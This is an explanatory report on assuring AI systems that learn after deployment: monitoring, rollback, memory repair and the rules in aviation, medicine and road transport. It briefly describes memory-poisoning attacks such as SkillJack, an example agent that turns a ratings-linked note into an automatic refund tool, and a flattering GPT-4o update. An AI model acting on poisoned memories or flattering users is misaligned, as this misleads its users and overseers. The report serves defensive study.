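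A machine that tunes its own controller may have to try a setting to find out whether it is safe. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and explores outwards. In an invented example, the current setting has a safety score of 10, the score must never fall below 4, and engineers know that it changes by at most 3 for each unit change in gain. Any gain within 2 units of the current one is therefore safe, because the score there will be at least 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. If the machine tries the furthest of these gains and measures a score of 8, it can go about 1.3 units further, but if it measures 4.3, it can go only another 0.1.

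Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt combines the slope limit with a statistical model. To judge a new setting, it takes the model's pessimistic estimate for a setting already known to be safe and subtracts the largest drop the slope limit allows between the two. It tries the new setting only if the result is still within the safety limit. In 2016 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a quadrotor's controller in flight with a version that uses only the statistical model. Both versions depend on correct assumptions about how quickly safety can change. If the true slope in the example were 5 instead of 3, the first trial could bring the score down to zero. SafeOpt also cannot reach a better group of settings if unsafe ones separate it from the settings known to be safe.

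All these tests need a lot of data for each decision, so testing every note is impractical for an agent that saves 50 a day. Its developer could instead test a day's notes as one batch and admit them only if the agent still passed. If a single note caused the batch to fail, the developer could find it in about six more tests by repeatedly halving the batch. But if the harm came from a combination of notes, each half might pass on its own.

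### Checking a system repeatedly

An update that passed its tests can still fail in use, where people and conditions may differ from those in the tests. The developer therefore has to keep checking it, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for only one look at the data. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the developer repeats it 20 times as the data steadily grow, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. With unlimited repetition, a false alarm is certain eventually.

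A sequential test keeps this chance below a chosen level however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is with an e-value, which resembles a gambler's winnings from betting that the system is unsafe. Suppose a model's error rate is supposed to be no more than 5%, and the developer wants to know if it has risen to 10%:

1. Start with an e-value of 1.
2. After each error, multiply it by 0.10/0.05, or 2.
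3. After each correct answer, multiply it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
4. Raise the alarm if it ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the developer checks after every case for years. If the true error rate is 10%, the alarm sounds after about 160 cases on average, and at 20% it sounds after about 35.

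A long period of good performance makes this test slow to react. If the model runs for 1,000 cases with an error rate of 3%, the e-value falls far below a trillionth. If a bad update then raises the error rate to 10%, the test takes about 1,700 more cases to raise an alarm. Engineers can avoid this delay by never letting the e-value fall below 1, but then a false alarm will eventually occur, and they can control only how rare false alarms are. This is usually the better choice for an adaptive system, because any update could be harmful.

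### Monitoring without the right answers

The calculation above requires knowing whether each answer was right. If a hospital model predicts death within 30 days, that information arrives a month later, which delays any alarm by a month too. The information may also be distorted because doctors acted on the prediction. A model that adapts to camera images on the road may never receive the right answers.

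Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a monitor for such models. It counts an answer as suspect if the model gives it too low a probability. In simplified form, it then estimates

error rate in use ≥ S − F

where S is the share of suspect answers in use, and F is the share of answers in older, labelled data that were suspect but correct. If 18% of answers are suspect in use and F is 4%, the error rate is at least 14%. The monitor raises the alarm when this estimate, after an allowance for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The allowance comes from a confidence sequence, a margin of error that stays valid at every check, so frequent checking does not add false alarms.

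The estimate is valid only if the share of answers in use that are suspect but correct is no more than F plus the share that are wrong but unsuspected. Suppose an update makes the model hesitant, so that more of its correct answers are suspect. If the 18% of answers that are suspect is made up of 12 percentage points of correct answers and 6 of wrong ones, and no errors are missed, the monitor would report an error rate of at least 14% when the true rate was 6%.

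An update can also make a model overconfident. Tent, which adapts a model by making its predictions more confident, tends to reduce the number of answers flagged as suspect, whether or not they are right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled examples and choose a new threshold for flagging answers.

In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor raised no alarm on ordinary images and raised one within 25 steps when heavy noise made the images hard to recognise. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label, even though it relied on that model's own probabilities. It failed with methods that adapt only the model's last layer until the researchers replaced those probabilities with a different measure of uncertainty. They warn that the delay may be too long where a late alarm is harmful, and that only labelled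 data can confirm that the monitor's assumption holds.

Evidence from outside the model removes some of the dependence on the model itself. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, suggests several sources for vehicles and drones. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the detection is probably wrong. A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames also suggests a fault, as does a rise in how often the car hands control back to its driver.

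They also propose deriving monitors from the safety case. If the case for a speech recogniser assumes adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect children's voices. When it raises an alarm, engineers work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They can then restrict how people use the system, or retrain the model and reassess only the affected parts. Partial reassessment requires knowing what retraining left unchanged, and the paper concedes that even small changes in data can have unpredictable effects.

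### Releasing gradually and going back

Staged release limits the harm an update can do before anyone notices a problem. A developer might first run the new version without letting it act, then give it to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Until the last stage, some users still have the old version, so the developer can compare both under the same conditions and tell whether a problem comes from the update or from a change in the world.

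Releasing an update to a small share of users reveals only common faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a product has 100,000 sessions a day and an update does serious harm in one session in 10,000. In a 1% release, that harm would occur about once every ten days, and the developer would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer must also measure the right thing, because users may like a harmful update. Users in OpenAI's small trial of its flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

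The simplest remedy for a harmful update is rollback, which means returning the system to an earlier saved version. The developer has to save everything that adapts, since combining old weights with new memories or alarm thresholds would make a system that nobody has tested. The saved versions must also go back far enough. With 20 labelled cases a day, the e-value test above takes about eight days to detect an error rate of 10%. If labels arrive 30 days late, the last good version is about 38 days old when the test detects the problem, so a developer who updates daily and keeps only the last 30 versions will have already deleted it.

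Rolling back a harmful update does not remove its cause. If the records that led to the update are still in the training data, the same update rule may produce the same harmful change again. The old version may also no longer suit current conditions, for instance if a machine has worn since the developer saved that version.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in such systems. It distinguishes between restoring what the agent has stored, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment. An agent can do these reliably only if it records which memories led to each action as it acts.

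### Why deleting a bad memory is not enough

Restoring last month's copy of an agent's memory could remove a harmful note, but it would also erase everything useful the agent has learned since. Deleting only the note would keep the rest, but the note may already have affected other parts of the agent. The refund agent described earlier might have turned its note about refunds and ratings into a general rule for complaints, then written a tool that issues refunds automatically. Its developer might also have fine-tuned the model on the agent's highest-rated sessions. Deleting the note would leave the rule, the tool and the fine-tuned model unchanged.

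In an October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, which plants bad records that an agent turns into skills. After the original records were deleted, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. Chen and colleagues call the evidence on repairing skills and other items derived from bad records sparse. They point out that one success is enough to demonstrate an attack, while proof of a repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could return.

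A method called MemoRepair tries to reach all the derived items. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, require the agent to record which earlier items it used to make each new one. When an item proves bad, the repair works as follows:

1. Withdraw the item and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly.
2. Rebuild the derived items from sources that are still valid, where this is possible and worth the cost.
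3. Test each rebuilt item, and return it to use only if it passes and any rebuilt items it depends on have passed too.

The team tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items remained available. With MemoRepair none did, but its design guarantees this if the records of which items were derived from which are complete. When 1% of the links in those records were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. Losing one link can hide everything further along the chain, so an item 20 links away on a single chain would be missed about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

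After deletions, the repair method restored only 22% of the items it could try to rebuild in one benchmark and 5% in the other. Many of these items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

A model's weights need to be treated separately from the agent's stored items. In a test with a fine-tuned model, repairing the stored items stopped the agent from using outdated ones, but the model suppressed only 12.5% of what it was supposed to forget. Additional training to make it forget raised this to 86.4%. Even retraining the model without the bad data reached only 91.8%, and it took more than eight times as much computing as the additional training.

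### Repairing a failed task

An agent may also have to correct a task that went wrong because of a bad memory. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace which steps depended on the memory, keep those that have other support, and repeat only the steps needed for a new answer. They compared this method with others on 150 simulated tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. In the table, "lasting repairs" combines the first two results and shows the share of all tasks that the agent got right both immediately and when the last request was repeated with the repaired memory.

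| Repair | Right immediately | Failed again, of those | Lasting repairs | Model calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the memories the agent had used | 34% | 43% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Repeat selected steps | 85% | 27% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Repeat nearly every step | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |

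The selective method produced the most correct answers at first, but the language model's repairs lasted better, and those made by repeating nearly everything lasted best. Lasting repairs matter more for an agent that will reuse the same memory, so the extra model calls may be worthwhile. The selective method was weakest on outdated memories, where 78% of the tasks it had repaired failed again.

The experiment provides little evidence about derived memories. Of the 143 that might have needed removal, the method classified 141 as having independent support, and it quarantined none. Its check for support is also lenient, since it keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget even if the remaining evidence supports only the destination. Wang and colleagues also told every method which memories were bad, whereas a developer would first have to find them.

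Knowing where each memory came from helps with that search. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory store. Removing everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on the paper's recovery measure, while a filter for suspicious content scored 0.036. When a useful memory from a trusted source contained a bad instruction, no automatic method could remove the instruction without destroying the useful part, so the paper recommends setting such memories aside for a person to review. A lesson the agent drew from its own experience, such as the refund note, could escape both source-based removal and the content filter because its source is trusted and its content looks harmless.

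Developers should check a repair by inspecting the memory rather than asking the agent whether it has forgotten. *MemSecBench* (2026) does this and also checks that harmless memories have survived. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems in which each failed to enforce at least one withdrawal of a record. Two could return a withdrawn record ranked above its replacement, although one did so only when the testers had overridden its default filter.

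No repair to memory can undo what the agent has already done outside it, so irreversible actions still need a check beforehand.

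## What may change after approval under current rules?

Regulators usually approve one version of a product. If the manufacturer later changes it, someone has to decide whether the approval still applies. Rules in aviation, medicine and road transport deal fairly well with changes that engineers test before installing them, but much less well with products that change themselves during use.

### Aviation

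The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they require any system, whatever its technology, to do its job and keep the effects of any failure acceptable. Detailed software guidance, such as DO-178C, is less suitable because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. A manufacturer may retrain a system on data collected in service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can update the system.

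Nobody can approve every version of an AI system that keeps learning in use, so the FAA wants safety assurance built into the learning process or the operating environment. It regards this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. Airlines already retest pilots periodically, but a system that learns every second could change a lot between tests.

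The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and gives manufacturers no established route to approval for learning AI. The FAA intends to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones before allowing it in more critical roles on passenger flights. This is sensible, although a good record on small drones would be weak evidence that AI is safe on an airliner.

Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, deals with models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. In November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general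 framework to particular areas of aviation.

Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's first proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning (training with and without labelled examples). Both methods can produce a frozen model, so including them does not permit a system to keep learning in flight. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint machine learning standard from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, covers only models trained offline.

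### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without seeking new authorisation.

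FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether software will make them automatically.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The tests need pass marks set in advance, and the data for them must be separate from the training data. If a new version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
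3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest version, which helps prevent the gradual decline across approved updates described earlier. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires the new device to match the version the FDA originally authorised.

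The guidance gives the example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A version that meets this condition needs no new submission. However, the manufacturer needs new authorisation to advertise that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, because the plan covers only improvements to the alarm and includes no agreed method for testing predictions.

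Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The developers had to show that the new version met the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and that it was not unacceptably worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The new version was also locked, so the update replaced one fixed system with another.

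Automatic changes can qualify too, as can changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set limits on these updates. It also mentions devices that adapt continuously to new data. In late 2024, however, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS* (2026) described AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation.

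Few devices have a plan of any kind. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, so the researchers probably identified plans differently. Plans may be becoming more common. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the consultancy Innolitics counted 12 authorisations in three months of 2026 that referred to a plan, including one that referred to a plan the FDA had already cleared.

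Other countries are interested in the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The forum recommends that plans have much the same three parts as the FDA does, and would only allow changes that keep the software within its original purpose, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

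China has been stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow a device to learn during use and requires a locked algorithm that always gives the same result for the same input. The manufacturer can retrain the model outside use, but a statistically significant change in performance requires a new submission, apparently even if the change is an improvement.

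### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because the definition says "may", a frozen model can also be an AI system under the Act. The Act's rules on learning in use apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants and many medical devices.

If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developer to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. The hospital models described earlier could create such a feedback loop. The Act does not set a limit on this influence or prescribe a way to measure it.

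Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the developer determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A developer might define the permitted change as "improved accuracy", which would cover almost anything, or give the exact range of every parameter.

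Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device law, which has its own test for significant changes. A change could therefore pass under the AI Act but still require reassessment under the device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the resulting cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change plans like the FDA's to the device law, but they would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

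The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the exception in Article 43 remains largely untested.

### Road vehicles

UN vehicle regulations, which many countries outside the United States use to approve new models, control software changes mainly through Regulation No. 156. It requires a manufacturer to identify the software versions in its vehicles and to assess before each update whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The regulation defines an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters.

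This fits a manufacturer that sends the same package to 100,000 cars, but it fits much less well if each car learns for itself, as with the adaptive following distance in the first section. The time gap is a parameter, and changing it from 1.8 to 1.76 seconds affects how the car drives, but nobody has sent a package and the software version is the same. An authority could treat the whole range of gaps as part of the approved design, or it could decide that every car now has software the authority has not seen.

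The UN's newer work on automated driving relies more on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. These could reveal that learning had made a car less safe, but the authority would still need a way to approve a car that will differ from the one it tested.

### One alarm under different rules

A hypothetical bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate exceeds their average over the past 24 hours by 30 beats a minute. For a patient who averages 80, the alarm is set at 110. The monitor keeps updating the average, but the alarm setting must stay between 100 and 125.

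This prevents false alarms in a patient whose heart rate is naturally high. It can also hide a slow deterioration, much as the adaptive workload alarm described earlier could hide overload. If a patient's heart rate starts at 80 beats per minute and rises by one beat per minute every hour, an alarm fixed at 110 sounds after 30 hours. The adaptive alarm setting rises with the average, so the alarm does not sound until the heart rate reaches the upper limit of 125, after 45 hours. Without that limit, it would not sound while the steady rise continued.

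The table shows how the rules would probably treat the monitor. The last two rows assume that a similar monitor watches a pilot or a driver.

| Rules | Likely treatment of the changing alarm |
| --- | --- |
| FDA | Possible, if the plan describes automatic changes for each patient, their limits and how the manufacturer will test them |
| China's device regulator | Not allowed if the regulator considers it learning in use; the manufacturer could offer a fixed alarm |
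| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the manufacturer described the changes in advance, but the device law may require one |
| FAA, for a pilot | Learning AI, with no established method of approval |
| UN Regulation No. 156, for a driver | Unclear, because the parameter changes without an update package |

The manufacturer could object that the alarm never changes, because it always follows the same formula, and a regulator could approve that formula along with every setting from 100 to 125. A regulator that accepted this argument would not need a change plan. The argument is reasonable for one number with fixed limits, but much weaker if the monitor retrains a neural network on each patient, since nobody can test every network that might result.

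The FDA wants evidence that a device changed under a change plan meets its pass marks. This evidence would be hard to get for the monitor. Most patients never deteriorate while it is adapting to them, so their own data cannot show whether the new setting would catch a deterioration. The manufacturer would have to test the update rule on recordings from many other patients, including some who deteriorated slowly.

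The monitor's alarms can also affect the data used to set later alarms. If a nurse responds to an alarm by giving a drug that slows the heart, the patient's average heart rate falls and so does the next alarm setting, although the patient may be no healthier. Article 15 of the European rules would probably require the manufacturer to address this feedback loop if it biased the alarm. A plan that tested the monitor only on old recordings could miss it.

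### Permission in advance or freezing?

The best argument for approving changes in advance is that a frozen model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change. If every correction needs a new application, manufacturers may leave known weaknesses unfixed. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a missed opportunity. With a plan, a manufacturer must also decide what would count as failure before it has a new version to sell.

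Freezing a model makes the evidence easier to interpret because every user of a given version has the same one. Investigators can then reproduce a failure and warn everyone affected. If each patient's monitor is different, the manufacturer needs a record of every monitor's settings to do this. Harm may also go unreported because, as *AEGIS* notes, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance.

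Permission in advance seems clearly better for updates that engineers test and release as new versions, provided someone checks the plan's limits and compares each version with the original. The case is much weaker for a model that changes its own weights in use. A plan can specify how to test such a model, but there is hardly any record of regulators approving one, and a manufacturer cannot list changes it does not foresee. For now, it makes sense to freeze most of these models and allow automatic changes only to a few parameters with tested limits.

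### General-purpose models that keep learning

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then evaluate it and reduce its risks, among other duties.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further training as part of the same model's life, so the extra computing should count towards the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In an invented example, a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations before release would reach the threshold after 100 days if its developer kept training it on data from users, adding 2 × 10²² operations a day. This could happen with no visible change in what the model can do.

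If the same learning were split across 1,000 copies, one for each customer, no single copy would cross the threshold for over 270 years. It is unclear whether the copies should be counted together, since each has learned something different. A customer who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, which everyday learning would rarely do.

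The amount of computing used for an update is also a poor measure of how much the update changes a model. In the MIT test described earlier, direct edits to a tiny share of a small model's weights greatly raised its maths score. An agent that learns by writing notes need not train its model at all. The agent may still be an adaptive AI system under the EU's definition, but what it learns this way would not trigger the duties that depend on how much computing is used for training.

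Other duties apply when a developer releases a model. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. If a model changes a little every day, it could be very different after a year even if no single update was substantial. A regulator could solve this by comparing the current model with the last one that underwent a full evaluation, or by requiring a new evaluation at fixed intervals. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly addresses the problem, because companies that sign it agree to keep assessing risks after release and to update their reports.

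Repeated evaluation works only if it keeps up with the system's learning. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, so a two-week evaluation could finish about 67 versions behind. Evaluators would also have to test the update rule and its limits, much as a device manufacturer would for an alarm that adapts to each patient.
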